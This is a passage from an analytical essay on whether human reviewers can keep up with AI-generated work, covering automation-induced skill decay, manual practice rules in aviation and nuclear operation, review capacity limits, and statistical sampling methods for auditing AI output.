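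If the software did cause the fall, the result weakens the case for manual rotation. The doctors were still doing some colonoscopies without AI, roughly the mixture of assisted and unassisted work that Mitchell and colleagues recommend, and their unaided performance still fell. They may have needed more unaided work, or feedback on what they had missed. They may also have tried less hard because they had come to expect the software to do part of the looking, and more practice might not correct that.

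If the detection rate of the software company's reviewers fell by the same proportion, about a fifth, it would drop from 60 to 47 percent, and they would catch between 9 and 10 faults a week instead of 12. If they spent a tenth of their time on manual work, they would have 450 hours left for review and would catch about 11, assuming the practice fully preserved their skill. If they spent a fifth, they would catch between 9 and 10 even on that assumption, because the lost review time would cancel the benefit of keeping the skill. Nobody knows whether code reviewers lose skill at the rate the colonoscopy figures suggest.

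### Rules about practice

Some regulators don't leave practice to employers. Gan and Gan describe the American rules for two professions:

| | Airline pilots | Nuclear reactor operators |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum recent practice | Three takeoffs and landings in the aircraft type in the past 90 days | Seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts in each calendar quarter |
| What the practice consists of | Takeoffs and landings | The operator's normal functions |

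A reactor operator who works too few shifts must work 40 hours under supervision before returning to normal duty. Operators also take an operating test every year, which can identify someone who has worked enough shifts but still can't do the job. They also practise specified emergencies that may never occur on an ordinary shift, using a simulator where necessary.

Neither minimum requires anyone to work without automation. A reactor operator may spend the required shifts mostly watching automatic systems, which is the situation that worried Bainbridge. Three takeoffs and landings are also little evidence that a pilot can fly the rest of a route by hand.

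The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, has dealt with manual flying mainly through advice. In 2013, after a rise in manual handling errors, it encouraged airlines to include more manual flying in training and normal operations. Three years later, government auditors found that the FAA was not in a good position to know how often pilots flew by hand.

The FAA's *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017), a safety alert to airlines, again encouraged pilots to fly by hand when conditions allow. It suggested they sometimes do so for a whole departure or arrival, and perhaps an entire flight. But it advised airlines against quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless they had scientific evidence for the number. It said the captain should decide case by case, considering the weather, traffic, time of day and crew experience.

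The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, is more hesitant. In *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), it agreed that continuous use of automation does not maintain manual skill. It found that European airlines' policies ranged from requiring full automation except during takeoff and landing to encouraging pilots to switch it off whenever possible below a certain altitude. Its recommendations, which are not mandatory, include manual flying practice in training and, where feasible, on normal flights, but it wanted a more careful assessment of when pilots should practise with passengers aboard than it saw in the American guidance.

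The regulators' caution is reasonable, because practising on real work exposes other people to the mistakes of someone who is out of practice. Simulators avoid this risk, and a software company can avoid it by having reviewers practise on old changes with known faults. Gan and Gan would borrow three things from the reactor rules: a minimum amount of unaided checking, a regular test without the automated aid, and a supervised return for anyone who falls below the minimum. They would base that minimum on the share of errors people must be able to catch rather than on a number of hours.

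They also argue that people can stay able to check work without continuing to do every task that taught them how. Writing code by hand may keep a reviewer familiar with the language, but it gives little practice in finding faults in somebody else's code. Exercises in finding such faults might help a reviewer more in less time.

### Why a better checker can mean worse reviewers

Gan and Gan show that an organisation may neglect practice even after weighing all the costs, and not only through carelessness or because somebody else will pay for the errors. In their model, staff check work with the help of an automated checker, such as a program that analyses code changes for faults. Sometimes the checker becomes unavailable, or the work changes so that the checker no longer covers it, and staff must then find the errors without it.

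The model borrows a measure called d′ ("d-prime") from signal detection theory, the mathematics of telling a faint signal from noise. The higher d′ is, the more clearly a faulty item stands out from a sound one. Evidence from different sources adds up as follows:

d′² = 0.25 + human skill + the checker's contribution

The 0.25 stands for what people can notice without any special training. If reviewers wrongly reject 5 percent of sound items, the share of errors they catch is

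Φ(d′ − 1.645)

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which turns the result into a probability.

Extra reviewer skill improves detection less when the checker is better. For example, reviewers might start with a skill of 0.48, which is very low on this scale, and gain one unit. With a weak checker that contributes 2.25, detection rises from 53 to 64 percent. With an excellent checker that contributes 16, it rises only from 99.3 to 99.5 percent, because there was almost nothing left to catch. If the checker is out of action, the same gain in skill raises detection from about 21 to 37 percent. Extra skill therefore helps reviewers who have an excellent checker mainly when that checker fails.

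Keeping people skilled takes continuous practice and training, because in the model 15 percent of skill disappears every period. Practice takes people away from faster automated work, and training costs money. While the checker is working, it has only a 3 percent chance of being out of action in the next period, so much of the skill built today will have faded before anyone needs it. The organisation chooses the amount of practice and training that minimises its total costs, including the harm from missed errors, and it chooses less of both when the checker is better.

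The results for three checkers, after each has worked without interruption for a long time, are:

| Checker | Routine practice kept | Errors caught while it works | Errors caught when it first fails | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

The organisation with the best checker has stopped manual practice and kept only a little training, because the first units of training cost less than practice. The organisation misses fewer than one error in 100 while the checker works, but when the checker fails, the staff miss nearly four in five, only slightly fewer than people with no specialised training.

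This organisation is acting reasonably. It bears all the consequences of its errors, and over the long run it misses 8.8 percent of them, compared with 15.0 percent for the organisation with the weakest checker. It does worse only during interruptions, when it misses 41.3 percent on average and the other misses 23.0 percent. If an error does no more harm during an interruption than at any other time, the better checker is worth having. But if a single error at the wrong moment could be a disaster, or if somebody is deliberately waiting for the checker to fail, the long-run average is the wrong measure.

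The organisation could instead commit to catching at least half of all errors, with or without the checker. In the model, this raises costs by about 15 percent for the organisation with the best checker and doesn't change them for the other two, which already keep enough skill. Organisations that don't pay for all the harm they cause have a further reason to let skill decline. With the intermediate checker, an organisation that bears only 30 percent of the harm catches 23 percent of errors when the checker fails, instead of 50 percent.

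Gan and Gan's numbers are illustrative and were not estimated from a real organisation. The central result also depends on the checker being a substitute for human skill. Some tools instead make expertise more valuable, for example by producing evidence that only an expert can interpret, which would give an organisation more reason to maintain that expertise. The model leaves out automation bias, so its reviewers make full use of both the checker's evidence and their own. Real reviewers who defer to the checker would catch fewer errors on ordinary days than the table suggests.

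### Why retraining comes too late

An organisation may plan to retrain its staff if the checker fails. In the table, new training takes effect in the next period, but the organisation with the best checker still needs ten periods to come within about six percentage points of the organisation with the weakest checker. In practice, training may take much longer to have any effect.

Gan and Gan give a simple example. Suppose that reviewers need a skill level of 1 to catch enough errors without the checker, that they lose 10 percent of their skill each period, and that training begun when the checker fails first helps four periods later. Reviewers who start with exactly 1 are good enough for the first period only. Their skill then falls to 0.90, 0.81 and 0.73 before the training has any effect. To stay at 1 or above throughout, they must start with

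1 / 0.9³ = 1.372

or 37 percent more than the task requires. The reserve grows quickly with the delay. If training took 12 periods to help, reviewers would need to start with 1 / 0.9¹¹, or about 3.2 times the required skill.

The calculation assumes that reviewers learn nothing from checking by hand during the interruption and that no one already in training becomes available. If either happened, the reserve would be smaller. An organisation can also bring in outside experts, stop the work until the checker is back, or reject more items on suspicion. If the reviewers with the best checker wrongly held up 20 percent of sound items instead of 5 percent, they would catch 50.6 percent of errors at the start of an interruption instead of 21.5 percent. All of these responses depend on somebody noticing that the checker has failed. If it keeps running but misses a new kind of fault, the staff have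 no reason to start retraining.

### A task that one person can do

All of the evidence for manual rotation comes from tasks that one person can do in full without the machine that normally does or helps with them. Participants in the 1996 experiment could look after the engines by hand while they steered and managed the fuel. A pilot can fly an approach with the autopilot off, and a doctor can examine a bowel with the AI off. Reactor operators work in teams, but each operator's duties fit into a shift.

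Gan and Gan similarly assume in their model that reviewers have time to examine every item when the automated checker fails. These reviewers may still lack the skill to recognise an error. The 21.5 percent is the share of errors they catch when they examine every item.

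## Why the remedy fails when the task is too large

Bainbridge wanted operators to spend part of each shift in manual control, but in the same paper she argued that monitoring the computer's decisions was "an impossible task". If engineers can fully specify a decision, a computer can make it faster than a person, take more factors into account and apply the criteria more exactly. An operator therefore can't check in real time that the computer is following its rules, and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. But if the employer installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, the operator has no sound basis for doing that either.

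Suppose a bank's software decides 1,000 loan applications an hour, using 200 facts about each applicant. A loan officer picks one application and works through it by hand in half an hour, using the ten facts that seem most important. In that time, the software decides another 500 applications. If the officer reaches a different decision, that doesn't show which decision is wrong. The officer may have overlooked something in the other 190 facts, or the software may have relied on something irrelevant.

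Bainbridge's argument is about checking in real time, so it doesn't rule out a slower check afterwards. It also concerns decisions with explicit rules. Nobody has written such rules for most of what language models do, but reviewers can often judge the work without them. A competent programmer can usually work out in 15 minutes what 50 lines of code do, even if an agent wrote them in a second. For code like this, the machine's speed is a bigger problem than the number of factors it considers.

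Martin Monperrus, a software engineering researcher, bases the whole argument on speed, holding that review works only when the producer and the checker handle similar amounts of work. A careful reader needs a few hours to evaluate one research paper, while an AI system can draft fifty in that time. Monperrus's rule is "never pair an infinite producer with a finite checker", which would exclude people from checking AI output. That goes too far, because a slow checker can keep up with a fast producer if each check is quick enough or if the producer has to wait. If neither is true, reviewers won't keep up even if they get better at doing the task by hand.

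### What manual practice has to achieve

People usually recommend manual practice because they are worried about reviewers' skill. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) asks whether the person overseeing an AI system could still do the job without it, and recommends that institutions require regular practice. One of its examples is a lawyer who, after two years of reviewing contracts drafted by AI, may be less able to notice what is missing from them.

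The 20 reviewers at the software company with 10,000 changes a week could all pass the Forum's test. Each of them can write a change unaided, but together they can't write, or even properly read, 10,000 changes in a week. If the company relies on manual rotation to make its review effective, it is assuming that:

1. People can do the task by hand in the time available.
2. The part they do by hand resembles the work they review.
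3. The errors that matter show up in that part.
4. The hours spent practising don't cost more detection than they gain.

These four assumptions are inferred, since neither the Forum nor Mitchell and colleagues state them explicitly. All four held in the 1996 flight simulation, where participants practised the whole task they later monitored and lost no monitoring time by doing so.

### Twenty changes out of 10,000

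Suppose that a change takes a programmer eight hours to write by hand, and that each of the 20 reviewers spends one day a week redoing a change that an agent has already made. The reviewers write their own versions without looking at the agent's, then compare the two. They redo 20 of the week's 10,000 changes, or 0.2 percent. Redoing all 10,000 would take 2,000 programmers working on nothing else.

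Writing changes by hand is relevant practice for reviewers because those changes resemble the ones agents write. But the reviewers will see few of the agents' mistakes. If 1 percent of changes are faulty, the 20 they redo each week will include a faulty one about once every five weeks, and an individual reviewer will come across one about every two years.

The chance of redoing a particular change matters most when one fault can do enormous damage. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), a critique of one AI company's safety argument, cites CrowdStrike, a security company whose faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows systems in July 2024. If one of the week's 10,000 changes were that dangerous and the reviewers chose at random, they would have a 0.2 percent chance of redoing it. They would be much more likely to find it by reading the changes,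 but redoing some for practice leaves them less time to read.

Each reviewer has 25 hours a week for review, so a day of practice leaves 17. The table compares this with no practice and with a one-hour exercise, assuming that the detection rate stays at 60 percent:

| Practice per reviewer each week | None | One hour | One day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review hours left for the team | 500 | 480 | 340 |
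| Changes read properly | 2,000 | 1,920 | 1,360 |
| Coverage | 20% | 19.2% | 13.6% |
| Faults caught by reading, out of 100 | 12 | 11.5 | 8.2 |
| Detection rate needed to catch 12 | 60% | 62.5% | 88% |

If the reviewers spend a day on practice, they would have to raise their detection rate from 60 to 88 percent just to catch as many faults as before. Alternatively, they could cut the time per change from 15 minutes to about ten, provided they didn't miss more faults. Redoing 20 changes would catch at most 0.2 additional faults a week, even if the comparison always exposed the fault.

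In general, if practice takes a share r of review time, it increases the number of faults caught only when

(1 − r) × d₁ > d₀

where d₁ is the detection rate with practice and d₀ is the rate without it. A day a week takes 32 percent of the reviewers' time, so d₁ has to be at least 47 percent higher than d₀. Practice could achieve this by preventing a decline as well as by improving on 60 percent. If reviewers who never practised fell below about 41 percent while those who practised stayed at 60, the day would be worth it. A decline as large as the one in the colonoscopy study would take them only to about 47 percent.

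These figures also limit what practice can achieve. Reviewers who caught every fault in what they read would find 13.6 of the 100 faults, plus the occasional one they found by redoing a change. At least 86 would still get through each week, because they would be in changes nobody had read or redone.

Practice time need not reduce coverage if the reviewers have time to spare. If the agents made only 1,360 changes a week, the team could read all of them in 340 hours and still have a day each for practice. Even with the larger workload, the company could keep coverage at 20 percent by taking the practice day out of meetings or other duties. Rotation is easiest to justify where reviewers aren't overloaded, as on a hospital ward or a flight deck with enough staff.

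### Insurance claims that nobody opened

Claims handling is a clear case of a task made up of many small items, each of which a person could assess by hand. The news organisation ProPublica reported that Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, had built a system that let its doctors reject claims on medical grounds without opening the patient's file. Over two months, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One medical director denied about 60,000 claims in a single month.

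At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. If a proper reading took five minutes, they would take 25,000 hours. The medical director's 60,000 denials in one month would take 5,000 hours, or more than 30 months of full-time work.

Manual practice would suit this task well in some respects. A doctor could decide a claim from the patient's file in perhaps ten minutes, the claims would be the same kind the system handles, and many errors would be visible in the file. In one eight-hour day a month, the doctor could decide 48 claims, which might well keep their judgement sharp.

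But those 48 claims are 0.08 percent of 60,000. If the doctor spent the whole month reading files at five minutes each, 160 hours would cover 1,920 claims, or 3.2 percent. Setting aside one day for practice would lower coverage only slightly, to about 3 percent, but the doctor's judgement would still help only the patients whose files the doctor read.

### A codebase written by thousands of agents

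If thousands of agents write a codebase (all the code that makes up a piece of software) together, the reviewers may have to judge it as a single product. They can repeat only part of the task by hand, since a product of that size might take a team of programmers years to write.

Some faults appear only when slices of the work are combined. Suppose one agent writes the part of a shop's software that stores prices, using cents, and another writes the part that charges customers, which reads the same numbers as euros. Each part would work with a counterpart that used the same unit, but together they charge customers 100 times too much. A reviewer who rewrote the first part by hand might also store prices in cents and conclude that the agent's version was correct.

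Mitchell and colleagues describe how such faults can arise in systems of several agents, when one agent fails to pass on information that another needs, or the other fails to ask for it. Nobody seems to have measured how many of these faults reviewers would find by redoing a slice of the work by hand, but counting pairs of parts gives some idea. A product with n parts has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so if the parts are the week's 10,000 changes, there are about 50 million pairs. The 20 changes that reviewers redo by hand form 190 of these pairs, or about four in every million.

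This exaggerates the problem, because most pairs are unrelated. Reviewers can also choose 20 changes that belong together, such as those that handle payments, and see many of the connections among them. They will still miss a conflict between the payment code and something outside that set. Some faults involve three or more parts, and a small set is even less likely to contain all of them.

Errors can also spread from one part to the next. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) warns that in large AI-driven searches for proofs, a weak check lets false lemmas (intermediate results) pile up. A mathematician who redid one later step by hand, taking the earlier lemmas as given, could confirm that the step was valid, but its conclusion might still be false because it depended on a false lemma hundreds of steps back.

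In *The Verification Bottleneck*, Achim (2026) models scientific peer review and distinguishes how deeply reviewers examine a paper from how many hours the examination takes. A broader project can take more hours even if reviewers examine it less deeply. Achim assumes that the hours grow without limit as the scope of the work grows, provided that the review still has to establish something of value. The assumption is about research papers and isn't based on measurements of software, but it seems reasonable for any product whose parts depend on one another. If it holds, no fixed number of reviewer hours is enough for a product that keeps growing, and a day of manual work each week covers a shrinking share of it.

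### Decisions in milliseconds

Some tasks are too large for people to do by hand. On 1 August 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, the code sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The code averaged about 1,500 orders a second. A person placing one order every ten seconds, day and night, would need about 15 months to send as many.

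A trading strategy that depends on reacting within milliseconds stops working at human speed, so a person trading by hand is doing a different task. The errors also differ, because a person might misjudge a price but can't send thousands of mistaken orders before noticing the first. An employee who traded by hand every Friday would learn something about markets but would get no experience of the kind of failure that cost Knight Capital its money.

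People can still practise stopping the system. Bainbridge thought manual shutdown was workable if a plant could run safely for several minutes while the operator diagnosed the fault. For somewhat faster failures, operators could gain time with responses they had practised on a realistic simulator. For failures within a few seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response, whatever it cost. If engineers couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they shouldn't build the plant.

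Nobody could have reviewed Knight Capital's individual orders, but the trading lasted 45 minutes, which was long enough for a person to intervene. If the losses had built up at a steady rate, stopping the system after five minutes would have limited them to about $50 million. Regular shutdown drills might therefore have helped far more than practice at trading. Someone could also have checked the code before it went into use, without having to keep up with the market.

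### Samples, simulators and smaller tasks

With rotation, reviewers may only need to practise on a sample to stay familiar with the work. A sufficiently large random sample can also show how often the AI system is wrong. Sampling does both when the items are fairly similar and independent, as many insurance claims are. But finding a fault in one claim doesn't correct the same fault in the thousands of claims outside the sample, unless the organisation traces the cause and looks for it elsewhere.

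Simulators and designed exercises go further, because an instructor can fill them with the faults that reviewers need to recognise. A reviewer who would otherwise redo one faulty change every two years could look for ten in an afternoon. Gan and Gan cite a review of medical training which found that simulation with deliberate practice worked better than traditional clinical training for specific skills. They caution that each profession must test whether its exercises reproduce the range of cases in ordinary work. Catalini and colleagues forecast that AI-driven "synthetic practice" will shorten the time people need to master a skill.

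Exercises also take less time than manual work. An hour a week would lower the software company's coverage only from 20 to 19.2 percent, and the reviewers could make up for it by raising their detection rate by 2.5 percentage points. That gain is much more plausible than the 28 points they would need after a full day of manual work.

A training exercise has to match the kind of fault reviewers need to find. Bainbridge noted that still pictures of a control panel could train operators to recognise some faults, but only those visible once the readings had settled. To learn to spot a fault from the way readings changed over time, operators needed a simulator that showed those changes. Similarly, a programmer who practises on single changes won't learn to notice that one part of a system records prices in cents and another reads them as euros. An instructor could build a small shop system with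 ten parts and hide that mismatch in it. Reviewers could then practise following one purchase from the price list to the customer's bill, which is a good habit for reviewing larger systems.

A shop with ten parts has only 45 pairs, so a reviewer can check them all. Reviewers can learn there what a mismatch looks like, but finding every mismatch in such a small shop does not show that anyone could do so among 50 million pairs. For very fast systems, people can learn in a simulator when and how to stop the machine, but not how to judge each decision before it takes effect.

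### Hiring more people

The company could hire more reviewers instead of choosing between practice and coverage. It needs 100 reviewers to read every change, or about 147 if each also spends a day a week on manual work. That is expensive but possible, and it would solve the coverage problem for a fixed volume of separate items. Naito makes a similar exception for a hospital that uses AI to help with diagnosis. The number of patients limits the number of results, so better tools and more staff may be enough to keep up.

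Hiring works less well when the volume keeps growing, and the company may struggle to find qualified people. Achim cites data from a major journal submission system, where people accepted 43 percent of review invitations in 2018 but only 22 percent in 2024. The number of invitations more than doubled, so the total amount of reviewing didn't necessarily fall, but editors had to ask about twice as many people to find one who agreed.

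There may also be fewer experienced people to hire in future. Catalini and colleagues describe a "missing junior loop", in which AI systems take over the routine work that used to turn beginners into experts. Manual practice could give junior staff some of the experience they would otherwise miss, which may be a better reason to pay for it than any immediate gain in detection.

When a team reviews one large product, adding reviewers creates more partial judgements that somebody has to combine. Gan and Gan give figures from ICLR, a large machine-learning conference where reviewers assess individual papers and area chairs weigh their reports to make an overall judgement. Between 2024 and 2025, submissions rose by 59.8 percent. The number of reviewers more than doubled, in the first year of a rule that required authors to help with reviewing. But the number of area chairs grew by only 31.9 percent,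 so the average chair's load rose from 11.6 submissions to 14.1.

Hiring doesn't help at all with decisions in milliseconds, because the extra reviewers are no faster.

### When checking is easier than doing

The best objection is that reviewers only have to check the work, which can be much easier than doing it. Jason Wei, an AI researcher, gives examples in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. A Sudoku puzzle can take a long time to solve, but anyone can check a finished grid quickly. Building a site like Instagram takes a team of engineers years, but a layperson can soon see whether it works. Wei adds that preparation can make checking faster. With an answer key, a teacher can mark a competition problem in seconds, and a good set of tests can check a program just as quickly.

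Wei doesn't claim that checking is always easier than doing. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Checking every factual claim in an essay can take longer than writing it, and testing whether an unusual diet is healthy takes years, although anyone can propose one in a sentence. Even the Instagram example depends on what "works" means. A layperson can see that photos load, but not whether a stranger can read private messages.

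Code can fall at either end of this range. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026), a paper on research done largely by AI agents, argues that reviewing someone else's 200-line script takes more focused effort than writing it, because the reviewer has to reconstruct the author's logic before judging it. That seems too strong as a general rule, since many scripts are simple or come with good tests. It is more plausible when a script's logic is unusual and its output looks reasonable even when wrong.

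At the software company, a change that takes eight hours to write takes 15 minutes to read, so checking is already 32 times faster than writing. The reviewers still cover only 20 percent of the changes. To cover them all in 500 hours, they would need to check each one in three minutes, 160 times faster than a person could write it. If the vibe-researching paper's claim held for these changes, each would take at least eight hours to review, and the team would cover at most about 60 a week, or 0.6 percent.

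The AI safety researcher Jan Leike says in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that people would struggle to evaluate an entire codebase written by a language model, because it might contain many subtle bugs. If another model points to a possible bug, a person can much more easily decide whether it is real. This can save reviewers a lot of searching, but confirming the reported bugs doesn't show that there are no others.

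The kind of check also determines how much skill the reviewer needs. *Ascertaining Learning* (2026), a paper on university mathematics, argues that overseeing work is easier than producing it when there is a bounded check, meaning one with a definite end. Open-ended modelling and research-level arguments have no such check, so the reviewer needs nearly the full competence of someone who could do the work. The paper cites research in which undergraduates were often poor at judging whether a supposed proof was valid, and some relied on its format or use of symbols. Practice would help these reviewers, although the paper doesn't require them to learn by constructing every proof unaided.

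Cheaper checking still may not stop the demand for human time from growing. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) models human effort on new work that is hard to check automatically as roughly

H = (ν + c) × E

where E is the size of the task, ν is the share that is new enough for a person to have to specify what they want, and c is the cost of checking per unit of work. Suppose ν and c are both 0.1. A task of 1,000 hours then needs 200 hours of human effort. If checking becomes free, it needs 100, but a task ten times as large needs 1,000. For routine work that programs can check, the paper expects human effort to stay roughly constant as the task grows. This is a theoretical model, but it identifies where easy checking would help most, which is work that people can specify once and a program can then check repeatedly, as with a formal proof.

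Manual rotation, in which reviewers regularly do the task by hand, addresses lost skill and attention but not lack of time. Practice may help reviewers read a little faster and notice more, but it doesn't reduce the number of outputs, and it usually takes hours away from review.

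## What reviewing a random sample can establish

The software company's 20 reviewers can properly read only 2,000 of the week's 10,000 changes, but they can estimate how many of the 10,000 are faulty by reading far fewer. A computer must pick the changes at random, so that every change has the same chance of selection. The proportion of faulty changes in a random sample of 300 will usually be close to the proportion in the whole week's work, and the reviewers can calculate how far off it is likely to be.

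The calculation doesn't work if the reviewers pick the changes themselves. The changes at the top of the queue may all come from one agent, and the short changes that people prefer to read may have fewer faults than average. If reviewers choose changes by risk score, they will see more faults than average.

A targeted search is still better than a random sample for finding faults. In an experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer that could look up only one line of a draft picked the faulty line 32 percent of the time, while a random choice would have picked it 15 percent of the time. But nobody can work out from that result how many faults are in the lines the reviewer did not look up.

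*Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves that no method can determine what a filter missed from the items it selected alone. The paper studies filters that select documents for people to read, but the argument also applies to code. Suppose reviewers read only the 1,000 changes that a risk score flagged out of 10,000. The other 9,000 could all be sound or all be faulty, and the reviewers would see the same thing in either case, so nothing they calculate from it can distinguish the two. To check whether the risk score works, they have to read some of the changes it did not flag.

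### When reviewers find nothing wrong

Suppose the reviewers read 300 random changes and find no faults. Some of the 10,000 may still be faulty, because a sample can miss them by luck. If a share p of all changes is faulty and reviewers notice every fault they see, the chance that n random changes are all clean is about

(1 − p)^n

At a fault rate of 2 percent, 300 changes would all be clean only about once in 400 tries, so a clean sample is strong evidence that the rate is lower. The usual convention is to rule out any rate that would produce a clean sample less than 5 percent of the time. The highest rate that remains is

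1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 20 is very close to 3. For 300 changes, the limit is 1 percent. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons, for samples of more than 30. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a particular complication can say with 95 percent confidence only that its rate is below 3 percent.

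Reviewers also miss faults that are in front of them. If they catch a share d, each random change has a chance of p × d of producing a reported fault, so a clean sample limits p × d and not p itself. The limit on the fault rate becomes

3 / (n × d)

If reviewers detect 60 percent of faults, as they do at the company, and find none in 300 changes, the fault rate could still be as high as 1.7 percent. To bring that limit back down to 1 percent, they would have to review 500 changes and find no faults.

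The table shows how many changes the reviewers would have to read, without finding a fault, to show that the agents' fault rate is below 1 percent, below the 0.8 percent of the company's old code, or below the 0.16 percent that would match the old weekly total:

| Fault rate to rule out | Clean changes needed if d = 100% | Clean changes needed if d = 60% | Hours of reading at d = 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
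| 1% | 300 | 500 | 125 |
| 0.8% | 375 | 625 | 156 |
| 0.16% | 1,875 | 3,125 | 781 |

The reviewers have 500 hours a week, so the last row would take them more than a week and a half.

The reviewers are also likely to find at least one fault, since 1 percent of the agents' changes are faulty. At that rate, they would find none in a sample of 300 only about one week in six. If they find one, the upper limit on the fault rate rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, or 2.6 percent after correcting for missed faults.

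If reviewers find no errors in a random sample of 300 changes, the upper limit on the error rate is almost the same whether the sample came from 10,000 changes or ten million. This makes sampling attractive when output grows faster than the number of reviewers.

### One disastrous change

A limit on the fault rate gives reviewers little information about any particular change. If one of the 10,000 changes would bring down every customer's system, a random sample of 300 has a 3 percent chance of containing it. The reviewers would have a 1.8 percent chance of both reading it and noticing the fault.

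If one of 10,000 changes is faulty, reviewers must read 9,500 of them to have a 95 percent chance of including it. If they recognize the fault only 60 percent of the time when they read it, even reading all 10,000 gives them only a 60 percent chance of catching it. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show that choosing more cleverly what to read doesn't remove the need for this much reading. To rule out m or more hidden faults among N unread items, reviewers must read a number roughly proportional to N/m. Ruling out 100 or more faults in 10,000 changes therefore takes fairly little reading, while ruling out even one means reading nearly everything.

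Sampling is most useful when no single mistake matters much more than the others. If one mistake could ruin a company, the company needs some other protection against it, however good the average output is.

### Accepting or rejecting a batch

Factories have long used samples to decide whether to accept a delivery of parts. In acceptance sampling, an inspector draws n items at random and accepts the whole batch if no more than c of them are faulty. The company could treat each week's changes as a batch and hold them back until the reviewers have read 300. With a detection rate of 60 percent, it would accept a batch with these probabilities:

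| True fault rate | Accept only if reviewers find no faults | Accept if reviewers find up to two |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 84% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 16% | 73% |
| 3% | 0.4% | 9% |

The strict rule almost never accepts a very bad batch, but it rejects about one in six good ones. The lenient rule accepts nearly all good batches, but also about one in 11 very bad ones. A company can reduce both kinds of error at once only by reading more changes.

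A factory that rejects a batch can inspect every part in it. The software company would need 2,500 hours to do that, so a rejected batch has to go back to the agents, not to the reviewers for another sample. Under the strict rule, a batch with a 1 percent fault rate has a 16 percent chance of passing on one sample, but a 59 percent chance of passing within five attempts if the company draws a new sample after each failure. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari require an organisation to fix its rule before it looks at the sample. If the organisation changes the system in response to faults, it needs fresh readings to test the new version.

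An organisation can also use a sample to approve a rule for releasing outputs instead of approving each batch. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) applies this to a system that releases an AI's answer when an automated verifier passes it. The method randomly assigns each task a passing threshold, and experts grade answers that passed. It then chooses the threshold that releases the most answers while keeping the error rate below a set limit, with a known chance of choosing wrongly. The experts have to grade answers that would be released, because the error rate across all the AI's drafts could be quite different.

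### Reading more where the harm is greater

Reviewers can combine a risk score with a random sample by using stratified sampling. They divide the outputs into groups, draw at random within each group, and read a larger share of the groups that worry them most. They then weight the results to account for the share of each group they read.

The company's reviewers read all 1,000 changes that its risk score flags and a random 1,000 of the other 9,000. They typically find 36 faults in the first group and about three in the second. The second group is one-ninth of the unflagged changes, so they multiply its three faults by nine and estimate that they would find 36 + 27 = 63 faults if they read every change. They catch only 60 percent of the faults in the changes they read, so they divide 63 by 0.6 and get 105, close to the true total of 100.

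If they forgot the weighting, they would estimate from the 39 faults in 2,000 readings that the whole week had 195, or 325 after correcting for missed faults. The weighted estimate is still rough because much of it depends on three faults. The true number could reasonably be anywhere from about 70 to 190.

The groups can also reflect how much damage a fault would do. The company might read every change to its payment code, even if faults are no more common there than elsewhere, because a fault there would cost customers money.

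### The documents that lawyers discard

American courts have years of experience with checking machine output that nobody can redo. In a lawsuit, each side must hand over the documents that answer the other side's requests. A large company may have to search millions, so software predicts which ones qualify, and lawyers never read most of the rest. To estimate how many the software missed, they read a random sample of the documents it rejected. Laboratories similarly re-examine some of the cervical smears they first read as normal.

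Elusion, the share of discarded documents that are responsive, can be low even when a review has missed many responsive documents. Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, give an example with a million documents, of which 100,000 are responsive. If 900,000 documents are discarded and elusion is 5 percent, the review has missed 45,000 responsive documents. Its recall, the share of responsive documents it found, is only 55 percent.

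Recall is hard to estimate when responsive documents are rare. In another of the article's examples, lawyers read 1,500 of 491,500 discarded documents and find ten responsive ones. The best estimate of recall is 67 percent, but the 95 percent range runs from 41 to 83 percent. Three of the five people who wrote the article work for Relativity, which sells document review software, though these calculations don't depend on its product.

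Lawyers who sample only the pile that the software discarded will also miss the mistakes of the people who read the rest. In *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (2018), a federal court in Illinois therefore ordered a stratified sample of 3,000 documents:

- 500 that the review had marked as responsive
- 500 that a person had marked as not responsive
- 2,000 that the software had excluded before anyone read them.

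An expert had to read all 3,000 documents without knowing which group each came from. The order describes a recall of 70 to 80 percent as consistent with an adequate review, but it sets no pass mark. The contents of the missed documents also matter. If the sample suggests the discarded piles still hold a substantial number of important documents, the review continues and the lawyers repeat the check as needed.

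In ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, Douglas Forrest, a consultant who has advised plaintiffs' lawyers, uses a hypothetical case of five million documents to show how much sampling the extra groups can change the recall estimate. Estimated recall is 76 percent when only the software's discards are sampled but 37 percent when all three groups are, mainly because the human reviewers had wrongly rejected about 300,000 responsive documents.

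In a study that the law firm Redgrave published in June 2026, a team of 24 people reviewed about 45,000 documents from a public archive on opioids, using software that learned from their decisions. A check of the documents the software had discarded found none that were responsive, so the software reported 100 percent recall. An expert who read 1,000 random documents from the whole collection estimated recall at 64 percent. Only 73 of those 1,000 were responsive, so the estimate could be off by about 11 percentage points, which would still leave recall well below 100 percent.

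The software company would have the same problem. Of the 88 faults that get through each week, eight are in changes that a reviewer read and approved, so a sample of the unread changes would never find them.

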